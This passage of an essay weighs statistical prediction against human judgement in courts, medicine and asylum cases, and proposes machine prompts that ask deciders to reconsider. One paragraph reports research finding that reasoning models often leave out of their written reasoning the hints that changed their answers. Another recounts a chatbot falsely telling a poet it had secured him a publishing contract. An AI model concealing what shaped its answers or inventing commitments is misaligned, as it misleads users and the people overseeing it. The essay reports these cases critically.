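Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend may affect the outcome, because officials act on it. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), point out that reoffending depends partly on what happens in prison. They cite research in which prison work and education programmes reduced the likelihood of reoffending by 14.8%. If a prison gave places on those programmes only to people with low risk scores, more of the others would reoffend, as predicted. If it gave the places to people with high scores, fewer of them would reoffend, and the predictions would look too pessimistic even though using them had helped to reduce reoffending.

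The first of these possibilities is the more worrying, because the usual checks can miss it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove this for a class of medical models in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Their example is radiotherapy for advanced cancer, where fast-growing tumours are deadlier but can also respond better to treatment.

A hypothetical example shows how the harm stays hidden. When every patient receives radiotherapy, 40% of those with fast-growing tumours and 60% of those with slow-growing ones survive for six months. A model predicts these rates correctly. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, to spare them the burden of treatment. Without it, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%, so 20 more of every 100 such patients die within six months.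 The model still ranks the two groups in the right order, and its discrimination has improved because the gap between their survival rates has grown from 20 percentage points to 40.

A calibration check would catch this, since the model predicts 40% survival when the true rate is now 20%. But someone who saw only that survival had fallen might retrain the model on the new outcomes. It would then correctly predict 20%, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger.

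A court can observe what happens to the people it releases, and a trial that randomly assigns a policy can show whether using predictions of reoffending made things better. Nobody can check whether a prediction about one person would have come true if no official had acted on it. But Solove and Matsumi go too far when they conclude that nobody can verify these predictions at all because acting on them alters the future.

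### Whether judgement is more than prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan combine several of these failures into a general case against systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They list seven recurring faults: the gap between prediction and action, poor proxies, changing populations, the limited predictability of people's lives, unequal performance across groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision and the incentive to game the system. Because these faults recur across applications, they argue that the developer should have to show that a particular system avoids them.

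Some system might still pass. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought no test result could justify giving certain decisions to a computer. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he responded to his colleague John McCarthy, who had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene because it treated judging as a matter of having enough information. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by following rules, from choosing, which requires a person who has lived a human life. He held that we ought not to give computers tasks that call for respect and understanding between people, even if computers could do them.

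Better accuracy figures can't refute Weizenbaum's argument. But if a statistical rule would jail fewer people who pose no danger, insisting on a human judge means jailing some people the rule would have spared. His argument is more persuasive when the human encounter is part of what a person is owed, as with a defendant who wants someone to hear an explanation. It is less persuasive when the person just wants the right result, as a patient waiting for a scan probably does.

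In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gives a different account of what machines lack. He calls the calculation that present systems do well "reckoning". He reserves "judgment" for deliberation by someone who is committed to understanding the world correctly and takes responsibility for acting in it. A system that only reckons has no concern for whether its representations match what they are supposed to represent. The pneumonia models fit this description well. The asthma rule matched the data, but it took people who knew about asthma and cared about the patients to see that following it would be a disaster.

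But Smith's standard is also hard for people to meet. A judge who sets bail in a minute from the charge sheet may be choosing by reflex, with no more deliberation than the formula. Smith's argument is a reason to protect judgement where people exercise it, but a much weaker reason to prefer a person over a formula when that person isn't exercising any.

Solove and Matsumi are more concerned with how automation changes a decision. Computers handle quantities well, so an institution that relies on them tends to give more weight to whatever it can count. A law school might program a system to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and earn high salaries. The system could then reject someone who would have become a low-paid public-interest lawyer, even though nobody decided that such lawyers matter less. In sentencing, people can end up debating how accurately a tool predicts reoffending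 instead of how much the risk of reoffending should count. There may be no correct sentence for a tool to predict, because the choice depends on what punishment is for.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, extends the point to choices people make about their own lives. A system may estimate someone's chance of succeeding in a profession, but it can't determine what becoming a person with that career will mean to them, partly because the experience may change what they value. Ji accepts that such estimates are useful for ordinary decisions, but they can make a future look more settled than it is.

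Solove and Matsumi also defend inconsistency, which the previous section treated only as a flaw. They argue that a bias that varies from one official to another does less harm than the same bias applied to everyone. This seems right for job applicants, who can try another employer unless all the employers use the same software. But the variation does little to help an arrestee, who gets one bail hearing and can't choose the judge.

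### What defenders of statistical rules can reply

Human judges also learn from misleading records. A doctor who has only seen asthmatics do well in intensive care has the same distorted sample as the model, and medical knowledge doesn't always correct for it. The selective labels problem affects judges as well as formulas. An admissions officer who relies on exam grades is using a proxy too. The biased costs in the health score came from earlier human decisions about whom to treat and how.

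Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether doctors corrected the score. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to the paper's own test. Picking the sickest patients among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. So the doctors did little or nothing to correct the score's bias, although they could see far more about their patients than the score used.

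Changing the target had a much larger effect. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers replaced the cost target with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Changing a profession's habits would probably take longer. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that the study was not meant to discourage the use of AI in health care.

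This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a biased score proves the case for unaided officials, but it depends on someone being able to inspect the score. Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, outputs and target, which is rare because most such products are proprietary. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule only because they had run a method whose rules people could read alongside the neural networks. In both cases, human judgement was most useful when people applied it to the rule rather than to individual patients.

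*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions to ask before building a tool, about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. An agency that asked them might sometimes conclude that it should not build the tool. Choosing a better prediction target would not have told Wisconsin's schools how to help a pupil, and it does not answer Weizenbaum's objection.

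### What language models change

Solove and Matsumi wrote that computers must strip away details they cannot process, leaving a record of what people did but not why. That objection is weaker now that language models can use an applicant's letter or a doctor's notes as written. They can also follow an instruction to weigh several considerations and allow for unusual cases, which Solove and Matsumi thought would be difficult for machines. Medical writing contains many warnings about asthma, so a model trained on it might well flag the pneumonia rule as suspect, but it would be rash to rely on a model to catch a danger that nobody has written about.

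Models that explain their answers only partly meet the demand for reasons, because their explanations can leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may mention such hints more often. People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Still, a refused claimant can use even unreliable reasons to find a factual error in the file.

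Giving a model more text to read does not solve the problems in the records themselves. Notes about asthmatics in intensive care still describe only patients who received that care, however well the model interprets them. Someone still has to choose between predicting cost and predicting illness. A fluent summary of a pupil's difficulties is not evidence that a particular kind of help will work. If officials withhold treatment because of a forecast, they can make it come true, whether the forecast is a number or a paragraph.

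Smith's objection may even matter more, because a system that writes like a committed person is easier to mistake for one. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them, told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and gave him a place to meet an agent and sign. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

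## The argument for letting a machine question a hasty choice

A machine that is unfit to decide a case may still be able to interrupt a person who is deciding it badly. Weizenbaum and Smith object to giving machines the power to judge, and their objections have less force against a machine that can only ask someone to think again. The argument for such a machine has four premises:

1. People make some consequential decisions by reflex.
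2. A machine can detect some of these choices, or some of the errors they cause.
3. A prompt can make the person reconsider.
4. People who reconsider correct more errors than they introduce.

If all four premises are true, a machine that is often wrong can improve decisions without making any itself. The last premise is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because someone who reconsiders can also abandon a correct decision.

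### Signs of reflex in court

Some of the evidence that judges decide by reflex comes from influences that have nothing to do with the law. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) collects many of them. In 106,071 American asylum decisions, judges were one to two percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous application. Chen attributes this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which may lead a judge who has just granted one application to feel that a refusal is due.

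In another sample of 22,282 decisions, applicants without a lawyer were 3.7 percentage points more likely to succeed the day after the local professional football team won than the day after it lost. Chen's list also includes the weather, the time of day, defendants' birthdays and shared initials. Anyone who tests so many possible influences will find a few by chance, so the football result deserves some suspicion. The effect of the previous decision is more credible, because Chen and two colleagues also found it among loan officers and baseball umpires.

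Even if an influence of this size is real, knowing about it does little to identify the decisions it changed. Suppose a judge grants a third of applications, and refuses 1.6 more in every 100 when the previous one was granted. The judge would then refuse about 68 of every 100 applications that follow a grant. Fewer than two of those refusals would be due to the sequence, and nothing in the record would show which. A machine that questioned every refusal after a grant would interrupt about 40 unaffected ones for each one it might correct.

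*Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses* (Chen, 2018) finds a different possible sign of inattention among screeners in the New Orleans prosecutor's office, who decide which arrests lead to charges. If screeners released people according to their risk of reoffending, the strictest ones would release only the safest arrestees. Their releases actually looked closer to random. Inattention could explain this, but screeners must also drop weak cases against dangerous people, so they could equally have been judging the strength of the evidence rather than the risk of reoffending that the model measured.

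### Predicting asylum rulings before the hearing

In a larger project, *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tested how much of a judge's ruling a computer could predict before the judge had heard anything. They used 602,500 records from the American immigration courts, which had granted asylum in 35% of the cases. Refusal usually leads to deportation. The researchers wanted to tell applicants their chances when the notice to appear arrived, so they used only facts available at that point.

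They trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. The program learned from 80% of the records, and the researchers tested it on the other 20%. They added facts in stages:

| Facts given to the program | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 71% | 0.74 |
| Judge and date of the notice | 73% | 0.77 |
| Judge and nationality | 76% | 0.82 |
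| Judge, nationality and date of the notice | 78% | 0.84 |
| All of these plus language, court, type of case, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and the judge's background | 82% | 0.88 |

The paper's abstract reports 80% accuracy from the judge and nationality alone, but its results show 76%. Someone who predicted a refusal every time would be right in 65% of cases, so knowing the judge and nationality adds 11 percentage points. That is still a lot, considering that neither fact is about whether anyone had threatened the applicant. Nationality matters partly for good reasons, since some countries are more dangerous than others. Judges granted asylum to 53% of Chinese applicants and 9% of Salvadorans.

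Some judges were much more predictable than others, and the predictable ones held fewer hearing sessions on average before they ruled. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these judges may be making snap judgements or may have decided in advance. Chen adds that a program reached about 80% accuracy with data up to the date of the decision, compared with 78% with the data available when the case opened, so little of what the courts recorded in between seems to have affected the result.

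### Other reasons why a judge may be predictable

The simplest alternative explanation is that a judge who refuses 95% of applications is at least 95% predictable, however long each hearing lasts. Dunn and colleagues recognise this, and their program did become more accurate as judges' grant rates fell. But they also found that accuracy varied among judges whose grant rates for each nationality were the same, which grant rates alone can't explain so easily.

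Predictable rulings may also be a sign that the law is working. Weber's *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* describes predictability as one of two traditional pillars of the rule of law, because it protects people against arbitrary power. If a war makes it unsafe to return anyone to a country, every judge should grant every genuine claim from there, and a program could predict each ruling correctly from the nationality and the date alone. Chen accepts that some cases are like this.

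Dunn and colleagues reply that courts assign cases to judges at random. If two judges receive the same mixture of cases and only one of them is predictable, the cases can't be the reason. This is a good reply for judges in the same building, but it is weaker across the country, because an applicant's address helps to determine the court. Dunn and colleagues even suggest that applicants might improve their chances by moving. A judge's identity therefore also gives the program information about the place and the people who apply there.

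The number of hearings is not a very good proxy for deliberation, because an easy case may need only one session and a judge can sit through four without listening. Chen also found that judges who often granted asylum held more sessions than those who rarely did, although both groups were predictable. He suggests that the generous judges were collecting information to justify their decisions. Given this pattern, few hearings may be as much a sign of frequent refusals as of a closed mind.

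It isn't clear whether a warning system should look for high or low predictability. High predictability could be a warning sign because a judge who ignores the testimony is easy to predict. Chen, in *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, argues that low predictability may identify the cases in which a judge is close to indifferent, so that a bad mood could tip the decision. Both ideas make sense, but a court that sent a warning for either reason could end up sending one for nearly every case.

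Chen proposes distinguishing attentive judges from erratic ones by comparing each judge with a model of that judge's own past decisions. A judge who does better than the model is probably noticing something useful that the data leave out, while one who does worse is probably swayed by irrelevant influences. A bail court could try this, since it can observe what happens to the people it releases. An asylum court usually has no record of whether a refused applicant was in danger, so it cannot score the judge or the model.

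The asylum study therefore shows that outcomes depend heavily on who hears the case, which is a serious fault in a court. It gives some reason to suspect haste among certain judges, but it can't show that any particular ruling was hasty.

### Telling judges what the program expects

Dunn and colleagues proposed that a judge could enter the basic facts of a case into the program and receive the probability of a grant, based on how that judge had ruled before. According to UNC School of Law's *Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary*, Chen wants judges to learn of such predictions before they rule, so that they can consciously examine possible biases. He also cites a study in which racial bias among professional basketball referees fell once they knew about it. That result is encouraging, but it concerns general awareness of a problem rather than a prompt about one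 decision.

It matters a great deal which rulings the machine questions. Suppose a judge refuses 95% of claims from Guatemala, then grants one after two days of testimony. If the machine predicted rulings from the judge's past decisions and questioned those that differed from the prediction, it would question this grant and none of the refusals, so it would protect the judge's habits. To catch reflexive choices, it would have to question rulings that matched the prediction, which for this judge would mean 95% of the Guatemalan cases.

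Comparing the judge with colleagues would work better. A program trained on the decisions of all the judges in one court could flag when a judge is about to refuse a claim that most of the others would probably have granted. Such prompts might make outcomes depend less on which judge hears the case, but they would also push unusual judges towards the average judge, who may be wrong.

Another option is to keep the predictions out of live cases. Chen and Ramos Maqueda, in *Incremental AI for Fairer and More Efficient Justice*, describe tools that let judges review their own past decisions or their court's. A judge could use one to look for patterns when no applicant is waiting for an answer. This would not help the applicants in those past cases, though, and it depends on judges wanting to look.

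Chen asked at the end of his paper on human rights abuses whether his proposal would change judges' behaviour. *Incremental AI* (Chen, 2023) reports a discouraging result from a study of decision support for judges. Following the algorithm would have reduced disparities, but the judges paid attention to it selectively, and disparities grew. A prompt that is fair on average can have an unfair effect if people take it seriously only for some defendants.

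### The surgeon at 3 a.m.

A proposal from medical ethics uses a more promising standard than a person's habits. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a kidney transplant surgeon woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the chance of a successful transplant was falling by the minute. The surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

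The philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a system that predicts what this surgeon would decide if he were well informed, clear-headed and impartial. They take the idea from Roderick Firth, a philosopher who in the 1950s analysed moral judgements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. No surgeon is an ideal observer, so the system has to infer the ideal judgements from ordinary ones.

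Researchers would begin by asking doctors and members of the public which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney. In early surveys, the vast majority wanted to exclude race, gender, religion and wealth. Almost everyone thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should count. Respondents disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants. The researchers would then tidy up the answers, add considerations that ethicists had raised but participants had missed, and ask new participants to check the list.

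The system would then estimate how much weight each person gives to these facts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't think asking people is enough, because people seem to be worse at reporting weights than at naming what matters. Instead, participants choose which of two patients gets the kidney, where one might be younger and the other might have waited longer. They can also choose to flip a coin, which suggests that the difference between the patients seems too small to matter. A machine-learning program fits a model to each person's choices and tests it on other choices by the same person. The model can allow for combinations of facts, as when someone favours patients with children but not a patient convicted of child abuse.

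The model would still contain the person's mistakes, so the last stage is to correct for them:

- For bias, the researchers hide facts such as race from the participants. Other facts can still act as proxies for race, as postal codes do, so they also compare the chances of Black and White patients who are otherwise alike.
- For ignorance, they give participants different amounts of information and measure how the choices change.
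- For confusion, they vary the number of facts about each patient from three to nine. If a fact suddenly matters much more in the longer descriptions, the participant may have lost track.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit they had not tested all of these corrections. Confusion would be especially hard to identify, because a fact may properly matter more when other facts are present.

The surgeon would use the system after forming his own view. If he favours patient A and the model's recommendation is the same, he can be more confident. If it differs, he has a reason to stop and think, or to call the hospital's ethics committee if there is time. He still makes the decision. The system is a machine check on his judgement, and it is also a form of cognitive forcing because it makes him think before he sees advice.

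An error here is a choice that the surgeon would reject after proper thought, so the system can look for errors without having the right answer, even where no later event will show who deserved the kidney. This kind of check also answers part of Weizenbaum's objection, because the values come from the surgeon, who remains responsible for the choice.

The model's agreement should reassure the surgeon less than Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest, because the model learned from his own choices and will share any prejudice that nobody thought to correct. Somebody would also need to have entered the facts about every patient beforehand, since the surgeon had no time to read the charts. If they had, a one-page summary might help him about as much as the model's opinion.

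In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a similar system that also borrows from Firth. Their advisor would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's own principles. It would be disinterested and consistent, like Firth's observer, but it would not assume that one set of moral principles is right for everyone. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would strengthen people's moral autonomy, because they would act on their own values more often.

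Starting from principles lets people examine and debate them, whereas a surgeon may not recognise the weights that a program extracts from hundreds of his choices. But principles are often too vague to settle a conflict. Someone who believes in both urgency and fairness still has to decide between a very sick patient and one who has waited for six years. Giving advice first also risks anchoring the user, as the mistaken assessments did in the Spanish experiment on the order of advice and judgement. A surgeon who decides before consulting the model has at least formed an independent view.

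### When a check helps

Whether a check reduces errors depends on five quantities:

- e is the share of the person's decisions that are wrong.
- s is the share of those wrong decisions that the machine flags.
- f is the share of correct decisions that the machine flags by mistake.
- a is the share of flagged errors that the person then corrects.
- b is the share of wrongly flagged decisions that the person then spoils.

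The check reduces the total number of errors if

e · s · a > (1 − e) · f · b

The left side is the share of all decisions that the check puts right, and the right side is the share that it ruins. As an illustration, suppose that the machine flags 5% of correct decisions (f = 0.05), and that the person corrects half of the flagged errors (a = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of the correct decisions that it flags (b = 0.1). For 1,000 decisions, the results are:

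| Person's error rate (e) | Share of errors flagged (s) | Prompts | Share of prompts that are right | Errors corrected | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 105 | 57% | 30 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 60% | 56 | 11% | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 65 | 31% | 10 | 4.5 |

The same machine helps a person who is wrong 10% of the time but slightly harms one who is wrong 1% of the time, even if both are equally willing to reconsider. In 1,000 decisions, the more careful person makes only 10 errors that the machine could catch, and it may wrongly flag some of the 990 correct ones. With these figures, the check does more harm than good when a person's error rate is below about 1.6%.

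The bottom row shows what happens if the machine and the person tend to make the same mistakes. The machine catches 20 errors instead of 60, and the person corrects only 10. A surgeon's model that reproduces his prejudices would have this weakness, as would an asylum program trained on judges who all undervalue the same kind of claim. Such a machine could still be very accurate overall, but to be useful as a check it has to be right in the cases the person gets wrong.

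Dividing one side of the condition by the other makes the separate contributions easier to see:

[e / (1 − e)] × (s / f) × (a / b) > 1

The left fraction is the odds that a decision is wrong. The middle fraction measures how well the machine distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones, and the right fraction measures how well the person distinguishes good prompts from bad ones. In the top row of the table they are 1/9, 12 and 5, which multiply to about 6.7. A machine that is poor at spotting wrong decisions can still help if the person is good at judging its prompts. If the person obeys every prompt, a and b are both 1, and the check corrects 60 errors but adds 45, for a net gain of 15. The person who accepts only half of the good prompts has a net gain of 25.5, because they also reject most of the bad ones.

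This arithmetic is why detecting haste would be valuable. In a hospital whose doctors make 1,000 hurried decisions with a 10% error rate and 1,000 careful ones with a 1% error rate, checking every decision would produce about 161 prompts. Checking only the hurried ones would produce 105 and leave two fewer errors than checking everything. A program could detect haste from the time of night and the number of patients waiting, which may be better signs of it than anything in the decision itself.

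The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. It treats all errors as equally bad, but a court may think it far worse to jail a harmless person than to release someone who reoffends. It also assumes that there are only two options, so that changing a wrong decision always makes it right, but a surgeon choosing among six patients can replace one mistake with another. Finally, it ignores the time each prompt takes, and the surgeon at 3 a.m. has very little time.

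The five quantities also affect one another. When nine out of ten prompts are wrong, which is nearly the case for the careful person in the table, people may stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. Both a and b would then fall towards zero, and the check would have almost no effect.

### Prompts that become a new reflex

People can respond to a prompt as thoughtlessly as they made the original decision, by confirming their choice or giving way out of habit. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026), a judge, worries about a subtler version of this problem, which she calls "discretion flattening". As legal AI makes fewer obvious errors, she argues, its persuasive analysis may leave judges less room to exercise their own judgement. Judges will find a fluent argument for reconsidering harder to resist than a number.

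People may also take less care over their first decision if they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. In the example with a 10% error rate, the check reduces 100 errors to 74.5. If the person relaxes and the initial error rate rises to 15%, the check corrects 45 of the 150 errors and adds about 4, which leaves 109. That is more errors than with no check, although the machine's record shows more successful corrections. An increase to just under 14% is enough to cancel the benefit.

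Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg discuss a related fear, that people who depend on a moral AI will lose their skill at moral judgement and so fail to notice when the AI is wrong. They reply that the danger is overblown and that the AI's designers can keep it small, but they give little evidence for this. Making the surgeon decide first should help preserve his skill, provided he doesn't start treating his first answer as a formality.

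### Prompts with nothing behind them

Before publishing the 2021 proposal with Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong helped test how easily a prompt can sway a moral choice. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge which patients should receive a kidney and gave them random feedback on their decisions, presented as coming from an AI. They found some evidence that the feedback changed people's judgements. Its effects differed from those of feedback presented as coming from human experts.

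The choices were hypothetical and the evidence is modest, but the result is a problem for the argument, because people who change their minds after a prompt may only be deferring to it. If 10% of decisions are wrong, random prompts will on average follow nine correct decisions for every wrong one. Someone who changes their mind equally often in both cases will then add nine errors for each one they correct.

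A prompt may work by making people think, whatever information it contains. A colleague who asks "are you sure?" at random might help a tired surgeon notice that he has confused two patients. But if 10% of the surgeon's decisions are wrong, random questions help overall only if he is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. To show that a machine's advice has value, a trial should therefore compare it with random or empty prompts and count how many of the changed decisions were improvements.

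### Fast judgements worth keeping

Some quick decisions come from long experience. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied experts such as fire commanders at work, admired their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuition's failures. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined when each of them was right and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains stable clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

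Their examples include experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before a blood test showed it, though at first they had trouble explaining how they knew. These judgements were fast but not reflexive in the sense used here, because they responded to the particular baby. A check that treated speed as a sign of carelessness would flag some of the best decisions on the ward.

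Asylum judges are in a much worse position to develop this kind of expertise. A refused applicant usually leaves the country, and the judge may never learn whether the fear of persecution was justified. Twenty years on the bench can make a judge faster and more confident without making the rulings any more accurate. The surgeon's expertise is probably mixed. He finds out whether a transplanted kidney works, so his instinct about a doubtful organ may be very useful, but he doesn't find out whether he gave it to the right patient.

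The conditions suggest using checks where people get little feedback, but the same lack of feedback makes it hard to train a machine to make better decisions than they do. A program can learn from millions of asylum rulings how judges tend to decide, but if the records don't show which rulings were mistakes, it can only compare a judge's ruling with those of other judges or with the same judge's other rulings.

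## Studies that compare the accuracy of people and statistical systems

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to build a table for predicting which parolees would commit another crime, using records of men the board had already released. According to Recht, Burgess chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

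Burgess then compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the cases of 1,000 men who had appeared before the board. His method predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors. The psychiatrists marked each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation | Could answer "uncertain" |
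|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Yes |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Yes |
| Burgess's table | 86% | 51% | No |

Burgess's table was only one point more accurate than the first psychiatrist at predicting which men would succeed on parole, and it tied with the second at predicting violations. Neither psychiatrist matched it on both, even though they could skip difficult cases and the table covered every man. Burgess hoped the table would make parole more liberal and less political, but about half the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole.

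### Pooling the comparisons

Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues collected 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Formulas had a 13% advantage in the 48 comparisons that met the researchers' strictest standard, though people often quote that figure as the overall result.

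Recht gives the split for both collections:

| | Formula better | About equal | Clinicians better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |

These results support Meehl's claim that formulas do at least as well as clinicians, though the two tied nearly as often as the formula won. The average advantages are also hard to interpret. If a clinician is right in 60 cases out of 100, a formula that is 10% more accurate is right in 66 if the 10% is relative, or in 70 if it means percentage points.

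The quality of the older research is a bigger worry. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews behind the belief that structured tools estimate the risk of violence and offending better than unaided professionals do. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a proxy for professionals' predictions. This is unfair to a judge who detained someone for another reason, because the detention is counted as a prediction of reoffending.

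The same group then found 31 studies that had made the comparison directly, covering 45,673 risk judgements (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*). The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement, and the result held after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias. This is probably the best evidence that the older conclusion was right about offenders, even though much of the research behind that conclusion was poor.

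A tool's reported accuracy also varies with who tests it. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites a 2013 analysis in which studies by a tool's own designers reported about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did. None of the 25 studies that a tool's designer co-wrote disclosed the conflict of interest.

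### Why doctors do better than parole officers

Statistical models have much less of an advantage in medicine. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of statistical models. The models had a median AUC of 0.73 and the clinicians 0.71. Of 124 usable comparisons of how well clinicians and models ranked patients by risk, 58 showed no significant difference, 35 favoured the clinicians and 31 favoured the models.

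One likely explanation for the near tie is that many of these studies broke Meehl's condition that both sides have the same data. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe, even if the model doesn't have that information. Doctors also often learn within days how a patient fared, and Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition needs this kind of feedback. But 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so the result may not be reliable.

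The models were better calibrated, though only four studies compared calibration. A hospital that treats everyone above a set level of risk may therefore need the model's risk estimates even if its doctors rank patients just as well.

Some apparent differences in skill are differences in caution. Suppose a doctor and a rule rank 100 patients identically for the chance of a blood clot, but the doctor scans the top 30 and the rule recommends scanning only the top 15. The doctor will miss fewer clots and order more needless scans, even though both are equally good at judging which patients are at risk. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that such differences in threshold probably explain the differences it found between rules and clinicians. If so, the better method for a given illness depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is compared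 with a false alarm.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared how accurately people and COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, predict reoffending. They recruited 400 people online with little or no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. For each defendant, the participant predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years, and learned immediately whether the prediction was right. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

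Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the test had been too easy for the participants. The short descriptions directed their attention to the most useful facts, and they could learn from the feedback. About half the defendants had reoffended, so participants did not have to predict a rare event. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants, gave feedback to only some of them, and added a test on arrests for violent crime, which were much rarer. They also fitted their own simple statistical model to the same facts.

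| Share of correct predictions | Any arrest (48% of defendants) | Violent arrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback (last 10 of 50 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own model | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no arrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The left column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result, and removing the feedback made little difference there. Removing it made a large difference only for the rarer event, because participants without feedback overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare the event was. But COMPAS's 89% accuracy was no better than predicting "no arrest" for everyone, as the bottom row shows.

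Ranking is a better test when an event is rare. To test it, Lin and colleagues used records from two states that rely on another tool, the LSI-R. Some participants saw the five basic facts, and others also saw ten more, about things such as jobs, schooling and drinking. With five facts, people without feedback generally ranked offenders about as well as the researchers' model did. With fifteen, the model's rankings improved but people's hardly did. In the state where only 9% of offenders returned to prison, the half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% of them when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by the model.

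These results suggest that extra information can widen the gap in accuracy, although people often defend human judgement by arguing that it can take in more information. But the ten extra facts were the LSI-R's own factors written as sentences. Participants never had a fact that the tool lacked, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, so the experiment tested how well they combined information, not how well they noticed it.

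Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism of the feedback they gave participants. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argues that judges and probation officers build up knowledge over years, so giving novices some feedback makes them more like professionals. His argument depends on professionals learning how their cases turned out, and Lin and colleagues reply that in most of the justice system professionals learn this late or never. Courts do know who missed a hearing, so the argument is probably stronger for bail than for sentencing. Neither experiment included a judge, so neither can settle whether feedback makes novices more like professionals.

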